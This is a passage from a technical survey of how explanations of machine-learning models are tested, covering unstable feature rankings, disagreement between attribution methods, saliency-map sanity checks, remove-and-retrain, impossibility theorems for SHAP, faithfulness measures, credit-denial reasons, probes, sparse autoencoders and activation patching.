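- It is complete if it ranks every pair of features, with no ties.

No ranking can have all three. Suppose a lender's records contain each applicant's income twice, as $x_1$ from a payslip and as $x_2$ from a tax return, and the two nearly always match. Training might produce either of these models:

$$f_A=3x_1+x_2\qquad\qquad f_B=x_1+3x_2$$

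If both incomes are 5, both models output 20, so they are equally accurate. But $f_A$ relies more on the payslip and $f_B$ relies more on the tax return. A complete ranking has to put one of these documents first, and a stable ranking has to put the same one first for both models. If that is the payslip, the ranking is not faithful to $f_B$. Putting the tax return first makes it unfaithful to $f_A$.

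The proof is sound, and Caraker and colleagues checked it in Lean, but its conclusion follows mostly from the definition of "stable". A ranking that has to be the same for two models cannot be true of both where they differ. This doesn't matter to an applicant who wants to know about the one model that rejected them. The theorem also takes the importance scores as given, whereas an earlier theorem by Blair Bilodeau and colleagues concerns what can be learned from such scores about a single model.

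Training must also be able to produce both models. If the two incomes were identical, a learner that always picks the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights would give $2x_1+2x_2$, which ranks neither feature first. Caraker and colleagues argue that the usual random training does produce both orders, though they call part of that argument informal. Correlation alone is also not enough to make features swap places often. In a dataset of breast tumours, two measurements of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98 swapped places in 48% of comparisons between retrained models. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, swapped in only 2%.

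Caraker and colleagues used the same dataset to measure how often neural networks disagree about the order of two features. The dataset has 30 features, which form 435 pairs, and they counted a pair as unstable if its order changed in more than 10% of comparisons. They also reran SHAP on one unchanged network to see how much of the instability came from SHAP's own sampling.

| What varied | Unstable pairs out of 435 |
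|---|---|
| 50 models made of boosted decision trees | 162 |
| 20 neural networks | 380 |
| SHAP's random samples, on one network | 47 |
| SHAP's random samples, four times as many per run | 18 |

Most of the instability therefore came from differences between the networks. The count of 380 probably overstates the effect of retraining, because each run also used a different split of the data. When Caraker and colleagues fixed the split for the decision trees, the number of unstable pairs fell from 162 to 102. The count of 380 also covers uncorrelated pairs, so it does not show how much of the instability collinearity caused. Some of the pairs may matter little to the predictions, in which case their order is unimportant.

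### Averaging over many models

Caraker and colleagues propose training many models and averaging their importance scores. For $f_A$ and $f_B$ this gives each income a score of 2, so the ranking is a tie. It is stable because it gives up on being complete. To rank two features that do differ in importance, with at most a 5% chance of getting the order wrong, they estimate that the number of models must be at least

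$$M=2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the true gap between the features' average scores, and $\sigma$ is how much the gap varies from one model to the next. If the gap is half as large as the variation, 11 models are enough. For the two measurements of tumour size, the gap was only 0.15 times the variation, which requires about 120 models.

Their experiment on that pair shows how slow the averaging can be. The order changed in 45% of comparisons both with single models and with averages of 10, and in 30% with averages of 25. It never changed with averages of 50, but this is weak evidence because they trained only 50 models in total.

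The averaged explanation may also describe a model that nobody uses. If the lender uses $f_A$, it would be false to tell an applicant that both incomes counted equally in the decision. The lender could avoid this by basing decisions on the average of the models' predictions. An applicant's Shapley values would then be the average of the values from the individual models, so the averaged explanation would be true of the system that made the decision. However, the lender would have to run every model.

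A simpler solution is to give a less detailed explanation. In both $f_A$ and $f_B$, the weights on the two incomes add up to 4. The statement "Income counted, with a total weight of 4" is therefore true of both models and stays the same after retraining. Caraker and colleagues recommend this kind of statement for correlated features, along with a warning that the order within the group is arbitrary.

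### When methods disagree

Even with one model and one input, a user has to choose a method. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used feature attributions. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. The data scientists cared less about the exact scores than about the top features, their order and their signs.

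Krishna and colleagues developed measures based on these concerns. Suppose one method lists a loan applicant's top three features as debt (+), income (−) and age (+), and another lists income (−), debt (+) and age (−). The methods pick the same features but disagree on the order of debt and income and on the sign of age.

| Measure | What must match | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | The feature is in both lists | 3 of 3 |
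| Sign agreement | The feature and its sign | 2 of 3 |
| Rank agreement | The feature and its position | 1 of 3 |
| Signed rank agreement | The feature, its sign and its position | 0 of 3 |

They also measure how similarly two methods rank a chosen set of features, either with a rank correlation or by counting the pairs of features that both methods put in the same order.

For a network that sorted news articles by topic, rank agreement between most pairs of explanation methods was below 0.1. On photographs, agreement depended on what counted as a feature. LIME and SHAP, which scored whole patches, had a rank correlation of 0.90, compared with 0.001 for integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels.

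On a network trained to predict COMPAS risk scores, plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed with a method that multiplies each gradient by the feature's value, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. As in the earlier multiplication example, the methods measure different things. For the linear model $2x_1+x_2$ at the input (1, 10), the gradient is (2, 1), because $x_1$ has the larger effect per unit. Multiplying by the input gives (2, 10), because $x_2$ contributed more to the total. The two methods disagree here even though the model follows a very simple rule, so disagreement of this kind doesn't show whether a network follows rules.

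Few people resolve disagreements between explanations by asking which question they need answered. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and engineers pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. When SHAP was one of the options, participants chose it 67% of the time. They were also asked how they settle such conflicts in their own work. In 86% of the responses, they described an arbitrary habit, such as picking a favourite method, or said they did not know.

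*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) suggests training models so that explanation methods agree more often. Users would then have to choose between conflicting explanations less often, and the agreement might be justified if the training makes the model behave more simply near each input. But two methods can agree and both be wrong, for instance if both test the model on unrealistic inputs with half the features missing.

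## Whether feature attributions track what the model computes

When two attribution methods highlight different parts of a photograph, researchers have no correct map to check them against. They have therefore looked for cases where they know at least part of the right answer. For example, a network with random weights has learned nothing about birds, so a map that is supposed to show how a trained network recognises a bird should change when researchers replace that network with a random one.

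### Scrambling the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this idea into a test. They had found that some popular methods produced maps much like the output of an edge detector, a filter that marks the boundaries in a picture without using a trained network. Someone judging maps by eye might therefore approve of one that has nothing to do with the model.

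"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tested saliency maps by replacing the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and comparing the new map with the original after each step. The randomized network serves as a null model because it is known to lack the mechanism the map is supposed to reveal.

| Method | How it scores the image | Effect of random weights on the map |
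|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | Slope of the output with respect to each pixel | Large change |
| GradCAM | Slope with respect to the last convolutional layer, which gives a coarse map of regions | Large change |
| Guided backpropagation | Like the gradient map, but discards negative values on the way back through the network | Almost none |
| Guided GradCAM | GradCAM multiplied by guided backpropagation | Almost none |
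| Integrated gradients, and gradient times input | Multiply slopes by pixel values | Signs change completely, but the outline of the object remains |

The outline remains in the last row because each gradient is multiplied by its pixel's value. Suppose four pixels have the values 0, 0, 1 and 1, and their gradients are 2, −1, 3 and −2. The products are 0, 0, 3 and −2. If random weights change the gradients to −1, 4, −2 and 1, the products are 0, 0, −2 and 1. A map that ignores the signs highlights the same two pixels in both cases because the other two are black.

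Adebayo and colleagues also shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new networks to more than 95% accuracy on them. The networks could only memorise these labels, and they did no better than guessing on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had recognised it. A developer relying on such a map could not tell whether a network had learned to recognise digits or had only memorised shuffled labels.

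*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the tests with eight methods. Randomizing the weights changed the attributions from every method that left the gradients unmodified, which fits the original results.

A method can pass the test and still be wrong. One that reported every gradient with the wrong sign would pass exactly as well as the gradient map does, because its scores depend on the weights just as much. It is harder to decide whether a method that fails should be rejected.

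### Noise that passes and good maps that fail

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point out that the easiest way to pass is to produce noise. Researchers often compare two maps $A$ and $B$ with a similarity index that includes the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C}$$

Here $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ measure how much the scores vary within each map, $\sigma_{AB}$ measures how much the two maps vary together, and $C$ is a small constant. If both maps have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.3, the factor is about 0.3. If the maps are unrelated noise, it is about 0, which counts as an excellent result. A program that ignored the network and printed new random numbers each time would therefore do almost perfectly. Gradients in deep networks are rather noisy, so noise may explain part of the success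 of gradient maps.

Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should keep some of its structure when only the upper layers are randomized. If the layers near the input do not respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them cannot respond to it either, whatever their weights, so the lake should score about zero before and after randomization. Many networks also have skip connections, which copy activity past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues scrambled single layers of one such network, its scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes remained clearly correlated with the original ones, so the network had changed less than the test assumes.

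This argument can justify a map that changes little while part of the network is intact, but not one that stays the same after every layer is randomized, as guided backpropagation's did. But guided backpropagation did well in another of their tests, which blurred the regions that each method scored highest. Blurring its regions affected the network's output more than blurring those chosen by gradient maps or integrated gradients.

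Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to repair the test in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In one version, they averaged each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the picture before comparing it, so that a method would get less credit for noise. Gradient maps then did worse, while guided backpropagation's result barely changed. But the gap in similarity between the best and worst methods shrank only from 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another. Either noise explains little of the original ranking, or averaging removes little of the noise.

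Their other version does not compare the maps pixel by pixel. It sorts a map's scores into bins, calculates the entropy $\xi$ of the resulting histogram, and measures how much the entropy rises when the whole network becomes random:

$$\frac{\xi_{\text{random}}-\xi_{\text{trained}}}{\xi_{\text{trained}}}$$

For example, if 90% of the pixels fall in a low bin and 10% in a high one, the entropy is 0.33. If random weights spread the pixels evenly over the two bins, the entropy rises to 0.69, an increase of about 1.1 times the original value. Hedström and colleagues expect a faithful method to give a large rise, because a random network has no orderly structure for the map to show. But a histogram does not record where the high scores are, so a map that neatly highlighted the wrong object would score as well as one that highlighted the right object.

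### Tasks with a known answer

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the choice of images misled Adebayo and colleagues. In a standard set of handwritten digits, the digit is the only thing in each image, so a trained network should respond to it and a random one might too. Similar maps would then be correct for both networks and would not be evidence against the method.

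They therefore built tasks in which they knew what part of the image a trained network had to use. In one, each picture contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or circle. They trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the added shape, both to 99% accuracy, so the correct maps for the same picture should differ between the two networks. In another task, they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the espresso.

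On these tasks, guided backpropagation and plain gradients both highlighted the object that determined the label, and their maps looked clearly different from those for a random network. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the randomisation test gives no reason to prefer either method.

Yona and Greenfeld relied largely on judging example maps by eye, a method that Adebayo and colleagues had shown can be unreliable. It is also less certain what the maps should show for the paired photographs, because the network was right only 77% of the time and could have used the baboon to locate the espresso. Still, the digit and shape tasks show that guided backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned. They don't show that it would reveal an unexpected fault, because Yona and Greenfeld knew where to look, and a developer who suspects a fault in a medical classifier may not.

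A formula can also provide a test case with a known answer. Suppose the earlier lender's two records of each income, $x_1$ from a payslip and $x_2$ from a tax return, always match, and the model is $f=x_1$. A score that tracks this model should give $x_2$ zero. Whether SHAP does so depends on the definition of an absent feature, a choice that Sarpong and Commey consider among the most consequential in Shapley methods.

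If the average income is 3 and the applicant's is 5, the scores have to divide a difference of 2:

| How SHAP treats an absent feature | Payslip | Tax return |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces it with values from other applicants | 2 | 0 |
| Estimates it from the features that are present | 1 | 1 |

In the second row, the tax return gets half the credit because the payslip figure can be inferred from it. That is a sensible account of which documents carry information about the output, but a false one of which documents the model uses. The replacement method correctly identifies the document the model uses, but only by running the model on applicants who cannot exist, with a payslip showing 5 and a tax return showing 3. A real network's responses to such combinations might be a poor guide to its ordinary behaviour.

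### Removing pixels and training again

The same problem affects the most obvious test of an attribution map, which is to delete the highest-scoring pixels and see how far the network's accuracy falls. A photograph with grey patches in place of those pixels is unlike anything in the training data, so the network may fail on it even if the deleted pixels were unimportant.

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured the size of this effect by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet photograph with the average colour.

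| Photographs and network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original photographs | 76.68% |
| 90% of pixels replaced, same network | 0.5% |
| 90% of pixels replaced, new network trained on such pictures | 63.53% |

The remaining tenth of the pixels contained most of the information a network needs. Nearly all of the original network's collapse in accuracy occurred because the altered images were unlike those it was trained on.

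Hooker and colleagues therefore proposed a test called remove and retrain:

1. Train a network and compute a map for every picture in the training and test sets.
2. In each picture, replace the highest-scoring 10% of pixels with the average colour. Make further versions with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% replaced.
3. Train new networks from scratch on each version, five times to allow for chance.
4. Measure their accuracy on test pictures altered in the same way. The further it falls, the better the map.

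They checked the procedure on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information. They ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the useless ones at the top. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed useless features, so the bad ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until they had removed all 12 useless features.

On three large collections of photographs, gradient maps, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than choosing pixels at random. Ordinary SmoothGrad did worse than a single gradient map, but two of its variants did far better than random. One averages the squared gradients over noisy copies of a picture, and the other measures how much the gradients vary between copies. Similarly, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021)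 found that on the small CIFAR-10 photographs, removing the pixels that integrated gradients, guided backpropagation or a version of SHAP ranked highest did not reduce accuracy until 70% of the pixels were gone.

The accuracy figures come from different networks than the one the maps explain. *GANMEX* (2020) objects that the test mainly shows how well a method finds the key features of a dataset. For the lender's model, $f=x_1$, an explanation that names the payslip is exactly right. But if someone deletes the payslips and trains a new model, it will use the tax returns and lose no accuracy, which makes the correct explanation look worthless.

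Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this problem but reply that accuracy should drop sharply once all the copies of some information are gone, which is why they remove pixels in stages. This helps explain a flat curve, but a map that correctly identified the one copy the network used would still score too low. An explanation could also score too high if it falsely identified a useful feature that the original network did not use but new networks would.

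*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that a retrained network can also use the positions of the missing pixels as a clue. If a map picks out a bird precisely, deleting those pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole, and a network may learn to recognise the silhouette, in which case accuracy would stay high because the map was good.

Blurry maps also have an advantage, according to *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023). Neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so a network can partly fill in a scattering of missing pixels, but not a large hole. When *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation* smoothed one of its own maps, the map's result improved to match the best methods. This weakens comparisons between a blurry map and a speckled one. It does less to explain why some methods did no better than random removal, because randomly chosen pixels are about as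 scattered as pixels can be.

### What a score leaves out

The experiments described so far tested particular networks, and a method might do better on others. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that SHAP and integrated gradients cannot reliably answer some common questions about a flexible model, such as whether raising a feature would raise the output.

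The main idea needs only one feature. Both methods divide the difference between the output and the baseline output among the features, so a single feature has to receive all of it:

$$\phi=f(x)-f(x')$$

where $x'$ is the baseline. The slope at $x$ does not appear in this formula. Here are three models with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1:

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Score | Slope at 1 |
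|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: $x$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B: $3x-2x^2$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| C: $2-3x$ up to $x=0.5$, then $x$ | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

Models A and B both have a score of 1, but raising the input to 1.1 raises A's output to 1.1 and lowers B's to 0.88. Someone who sees only the score therefore cannot tell whether raising the input would raise or lower the output. Models A and C behave identically near 1, but their scores have opposite signs. A score of 0 also doesn't mean that small changes to the input have no effect. At an input of 1.5, model B's score is 0 because its output is 0, the same as at the baseline, but its slope there is −3.

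As in the earlier multiplication example, these scores are correct, but it is a mistake to use them to predict what a small change would do. Bilodeau and colleagues found this mistake in research on cancer trials, where researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival. A rule could also get a value near zero by improving survival in some combinations with other rules and reducing it in others.

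With many features, the scores for the others might seem to supply what is missing. The theorem rules this out under the following conditions:

- The method is complete, so its scores add up to the output minus the average baseline output.
- It is linear. If the model only adds up separate functions of each feature, each score depends only on that feature's own function.
- The baseline includes values outside the range of changes the user is asking about. A black image usually satisfies this.
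- The type of model is flexible enough to behave in any of the ways in question near $x$ and to follow straight-line pieces elsewhere. Ordinary ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy this.

Suppose a user has to decide from the scores whether the output rises or falls with a feature. Let $p$ be the user's lowest chance of being right about any model that rises, and $q$ the lowest chance for any model that falls. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, however the user interprets the scores,

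$$p+q\le 1$$

Tossing a coin gives $p=q=0.5$, which is just as good. The proof, like the change from model A to model C, keeps a model's behaviour near $x$ fixed and changes it elsewhere until the score takes any chosen value. Two models with opposite behaviour near $x$ can therefore have the same score.

The theorem applies whether or not a network interpolates. Model B follows a short formula, while the earlier model joins stored squares, and the scores don't show the slope of either. A user who knew the form of the rule could learn more from the scores. For example, if the user knew that a model was linear and that the input was above the baseline, a positive score would guarantee a positive slope. But people usually want explanations of networks whose workings nobody knows, and the scores are least informative about those networks.

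### Typical networks and direct questions

A worst-case guarantee may have little bearing on the networks people actually train, since nobody designed them to mislead users. Bilodeau and colleagues partly answer this objection with a simple family of curves, $ax^2-x$. At an input of 1, with baseline values that average 0 and whose squares average 0.75, the attribution score is $0.25a-1$ and the slope is $2a-1$, so their signs differ whenever $a$ is between 0.5 and 4. If $a$ is drawn from a standard normal distribution, that happens 31% of the time.

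They also tested real networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. For each of 20 examples, they moved one feature up and down by up to a tenth of its range and recorded the network's output. From this they determined whether raising the feature helped and whether the network was especially sensitive to it. They then tried to answer both questions from the attribution scores.

SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which describe the model's behaviour close to the input, sometimes did much better on tabular data. On images, every method was close to guessing. The image test was hard because it evaluated the methods on single pixels, and few people read a heat map that way. A method might fail it and still pick out a dog's head. The results for tabular data are more worrying, since a lender or a doctor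 often wants to know about one column.

The gradient gives the right direction for a small enough change, but that change may be too small to matter, as with the sine function. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest the more direct approach of running the model on the changes one cares about. Suppose a model's output never changes faster than its input, and a user wants to know whether raising a feature by up to 0.05 could move the output by 0.01. Five queries, at increases of 0.005, 0.015, 0.025, 0.035 and 0.045, are enough. Any increase in the range is within 0.005 of one of them, so if the output moves by 0.01 anywhere in the range, it will change by at least 0.005 at one or more of the queries.

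The number of queries needed rises steeply when several features change together. For ten pixels that might contain a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 random queries would detect a similar effect more than 90% of the time. The calculation also requires a limit on how fast the output can change, which may be unknown or very high for a real network. Direct queries are therefore practical for a few features and a precise question, but not for a general search through a photograph. Oh defends post-hoc explanations in science and takes the theorem as support for methods designed for a particular task.

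### Three measures that disagree

If the right explanation depends on the question, the right measure of faithfulness does too. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) compares three common measures. Let $s(x)$ be the model's score for its own prediction, such as the probability it gives to "negative review", and let $R$ be the set of words or features an explanation picks out.

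$$\text{sufficiency}=s(x)-s(\text{only }R)$$
$$\text{comprehensiveness}=s(x)-s(\text{everything except }R)$$

Low sufficiency is good, because it means that the selected words nearly support the prediction by themselves. High comprehensiveness is good, because it means that the prediction suffers without them. Infidelity applies to explanations that give each feature a number $\phi_i$. It changes the input by some amount $I$, uses the numbers to predict the change in the score, and averages the squared error:

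$$\text{infidelity}=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\bigl(\phi\cdot I-[s(x)-s(x-I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

Low infidelity is good.

A review that contains only the words "dull, not funny" is enough to make two of these measures disagree. Suppose a model gives the following probabilities that the review is negative:

| Words the model receives | Probability of "negative" |
|---|---|
| dull, not funny | 0.95 |
| dull | 0.80 |
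| not | 0.55 |
| not funny | 0.90 |
| dull, funny | 0.50 |

Suppose one explanation highlights "dull" and another highlights "not". "Dull" has a sufficiency of 0.15 and "not" has 0.40, so "dull" is the better explanation by that measure, where lower is better. "Not" is better by comprehensiveness, which measures how much the probability falls when the highlighted word is removed. Removing "not" lowers the probability by 0.45, while removing "dull" lowers it by only 0.05 because "not funny" is negative enough without it.

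Both results are reasonable. "Dull" is almost enough on its own to produce the prediction, but the prediction depends more on "not". Highlighting a word does not show whether the word is almost enough for the prediction or whether the prediction depends heavily on it.

Shanklin and colleagues constructed a model with four features in which all three measures disagree. Its full score is 20, and removing the features one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They compared three explanations, each of which ranks a different pair of features highest:

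| Top two features | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation is the best by one measure. The explanation in the top row perfectly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, but ranks last on the other two measures, which keep or remove features in pairs. Adding a feature never lowers the model's score, so these results don't depend on a contrived model that counts extra evidence against an output.

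Shanklin and colleagues trace such disagreements to three choices: how to change the input, which model responses count in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They argue that the word "faithful" leaves these choices open, so different measures estimate different quantities. People should choose a measure based on what the explanation is for, and should publish their reasons. This would at least make it harder for a company to try several measures and report only the most flattering one.

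Their framework covers only tests that change the input and leave the model fixed, so it cannot distinguish the two multiplication programs from earlier.

### Reasons for refusing credit

US law requires a choice of this kind. A lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant the "principal reasons". The official interpretation requires them to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, but it does not prescribe a method for finding them. Shanklin and colleagues report that the federal consumer-finance regulator said in 2022 that this duty applies fully to complex algorithms. The regulator withdrew that guidance in 2025, but the duty remains in force.

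Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a method based on Shapley values. They group related columns into factors, compare the applicant with a reference profile that the model would approve, and divide the difference in risk score among the factors. The notice lists the factors with the largest shares.

The choice of reference profile matters, as it does for any baseline. In their illustration, the Wells Fargo researchers used an applicant at the favourable 75th percentile on every measure. Shanklin and colleagues think a profile just above the approval threshold would fit the law's purpose better, because a notice is supposed to show people where they fell short. Someone might earn far less than a strong applicant and still earn enough for approval.

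Dividing the difference is harder. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 to the risk score, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 and recent applications for credit add 2.5, whatever else is in the file.

| Factor | Shapley share | Fall in risk if the applicant corrects only this |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
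| Heavy use of credit | 2 | 4 |
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent applications | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would list missed payments and recent applications, but the applicant would gain more by correcting either of the other factors. The notice would give the applicant no reason to check the record of credit use for errors.

Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would fix this example but fail in others. Suppose the model adds 4 if at least one of two factors is bad, and both are bad. Correcting one changes nothing, so both would appear harmless, whereas the Shapley method gives each a share of 2. Shanklin and colleagues offer no rule that handles every case, but they conclude that a lender who uses Shapley shares needs to explain why dividing responsibility should matter more than showing applicants what to correct.

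A lender can run its own model, so it does not have to rely on a single ranking. With ten factors, there are 55 ways to correct one or two of them, and the lender could try them all to see which would have led to approval.

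## Whether explanations of a network's internal parts pass the same tests

Trying out every correction can show a lender how its model's outputs respond, but not what the model does inside. To learn that, researchers have to examine the network's internal activity. Like the heat maps, several of their methods produce convincing explanations even for networks with random weights.

### Reading a concept from a layer

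A probe is a small classifier used to test whether a layer's activity contains some piece of information, such as whether a film review is positive. A researcher runs the network on labelled reviews, records one layer's activity for each, and trains the probe to predict the label from that activity. If the probe does well on new reviews, the layer contains information about the label.

But a layer may contain the information only because the input did. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a test on BERT, an early language model, with 1,000 sentences from film reviews. Probes on every layer of the trained model predicted the sentiment much better than guessing. The same kind of probe was then fitted to 100 copies of BERT with random weights, which serve as null models. The comparison gives a p-value, roughly the chance of such a good result if training had made no difference:

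$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of random networks that do at least as well}}{1+\text{number of random networks}}$$

If 7 of the 100 random networks matched the trained one, for example, $p$ would be 8/101, or about 0.08, above the usual limit of 0.05. No layer of the trained model was reliably better than the random copies by this test. A random network turns the word "terrible" into meaningless numbers, but the numbers are much the same each time, so a probe can still learn to recognise the word.

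However, probes that predicted parts of speech, such as noun or verb, did better on the middle layers of BERT than on the random copies. In Pythia-160m, a small language model, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The embeddings, which are the numbers that represent words before the first layer, already gave an $R^2$ of about 0.45. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 0.38, and the trained layers ended clearly above that. Training the layers therefore helped, but most of what the probe found was already in the embeddings.

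As with the force in the orbit networks, a probe's success does not show that the trained network uses the information the probe decodes, even if the probe does better on that network than on every random one.

### Autoencoders trained on random networks

A researcher who uses a probe has to choose the concept in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that searches for concepts by itself. The usual procedure is as follows:

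1. Record a layer's activity $x$, which is a list of numbers, at millions of points in a large body of text.
2. Train the autoencoder to turn $x$ into a much longer list $z$, in which nearly every entry is zero, and to rebuild $x$ from it as $x\approx b+\sum_i z_i d_i$. Each $d_i$ is a fixed direction that researchers hope stands for one concept, and $b$ is a constant.
3. For each entry, collect the passages in which $z_i$ is largest and ask a language model to describe what they have in common.
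4. Score the description by how well a language model can use it to predict where the entry is active in other passages.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this procedure to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on the ordinary models and on versions with random weights. As a control, they gave each word a new random code every time it appeared, so that no entry could respond consistently to that word.

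In the largest model, the description scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between the two versions was wider in the smaller models. Measures of how well the autoencoder reconstructed the activity were also often similar for both versions.

In the trained model, however, entries in later layers responded to a wider range of words, while in the random versions they still responded to only one or a few. An entry active only on the word "court" is easy to describe, and its description rightly gets a high score. An entry active on legal disputes, whatever words describe them, would be better evidence that the network had learned something. The usual score does not distinguish between the two, so Heap and colleagues recommend comparing every result with a random network and measuring how abstract the concepts are.

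This is not evidence that autoencoders find only trivial features. Heap and colleagues cite one study in which the scores did distinguish trained single-layer networks from random ones, and another in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained chess networks than in random ones.

Autoencoders also miss some of the activity. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimates how much worse a language model predicts text when an autoencoder's version of one layer's activity replaces the original. The model usually did no better than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. An explanation based on the autoencoder may therefore leave out information the model uses.

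### Scores compared with interventions

A correctly described feature may still have little effect on the output. Researchers can measure its effect by switching the feature off or increasing it, which they call steering, and seeing how the output changes.

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested whether attribution scores predict these effects. They used GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters, and an autoencoder with 32,768 features. They trained probes to predict the sentiment of film reviews from the features, then used SHAP to score how much each feature contributed to the probes' predictions. They then steered 116 features and measured how much steering each one changed the language model's preference for the word "wonderful" over "awful".

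| SHAP scores compared with steering | Linear probe | Small neural network as probe |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the effect | 0.256 | 0.279 |
| Direction of the effect | −0.054 | −0.157 |

These are rank correlations, and neither figure for direction differs reliably from zero. SHAP, integrated gradients and a simpler gradient method agreed much better with one another, at 0.42 to 0.80 for the neural-network probe. Agreement between methods is therefore poor evidence that they have found what drives the model.

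The poor result for direction comes partly from averaging the SHAP scores. For a linear probe, a feature's SHAP score is its weight multiplied by the difference between its activity and its average activity. Over many sentences, the positive and negative differences nearly cancel, so the average score gives little information about direction. The probe's weights do not cancel in this way, and they had a correlation of 0.410 with the direction of the steering effects. The test also compares each feature's contribution to the probe's prediction with the language model's behaviour, so SHAP could describe the probe correctly and still fail if the language model uses different features.

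Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew what had changed. When they added an emotional clause to a neutral sentence, SHAP ranked a feature that had changed above one that had not about 79% of the time. When they deleted the only emotional word from a sentence, it did so 52% of the time, about the same as guessing.

### Eighty-five circuits for one small network

Activation patching tests a part of the network directly, much as Lindsey and colleagues did when they replaced "Texas" with "California". A researcher runs the network on two inputs and copies one part's activity from the first run into the second. If the answer changes to the one for the first input, that part carries information the answer depends on. To find a circuit, researchers repeat this for many parts, keep the ones that affect the answer, and check whether those parts can reproduce the behaviour without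 the rest.

Experiments on a network's internal parts can support more than one explanation of how it works. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, showed this with a network small enough to test every possible circuit. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 different circuits that each gave the right answers on their own. When they interpreted each neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, they found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

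An even smaller network shows how one neuron can have several interpretations. It has inputs $A$ and $B$ and two neurons:

$$P=\max(0,\,3A-2B),\qquad Q=\max(0,\,3B-2A)$$

Its output is 1 if $P+Q$ is above 2.5, and 0 otherwise.

| $A$ | $B$ | $P$ | $Q$ | $P+Q$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

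An analyst has to decide which values count as "on". If only 3 counts, $P$ means "$A$ but not $B$", $Q$ means "$B$ but not $A$", and the output is 1 if either neuron is on. If every value above 0 counts, $P$ copies $A$, $Q$ copies $B$, and the output step computes XOR. Both explanations fit every row of the table, but they differ on where in the network the important step happens.

Patching can decide between them. Suppose the input is (1, 0), but the analyst sets $P$ to 1, the value it has for (1, 1). If only 3 counts as "on", both neurons are off and the output should be 0. If every value above 0 counts, $P$ is still on and $Q$ is off, so the output should be 1. The sum is 1, so the network outputs 0, which refutes the explanation that $P$ and $Q$ copy the inputs.

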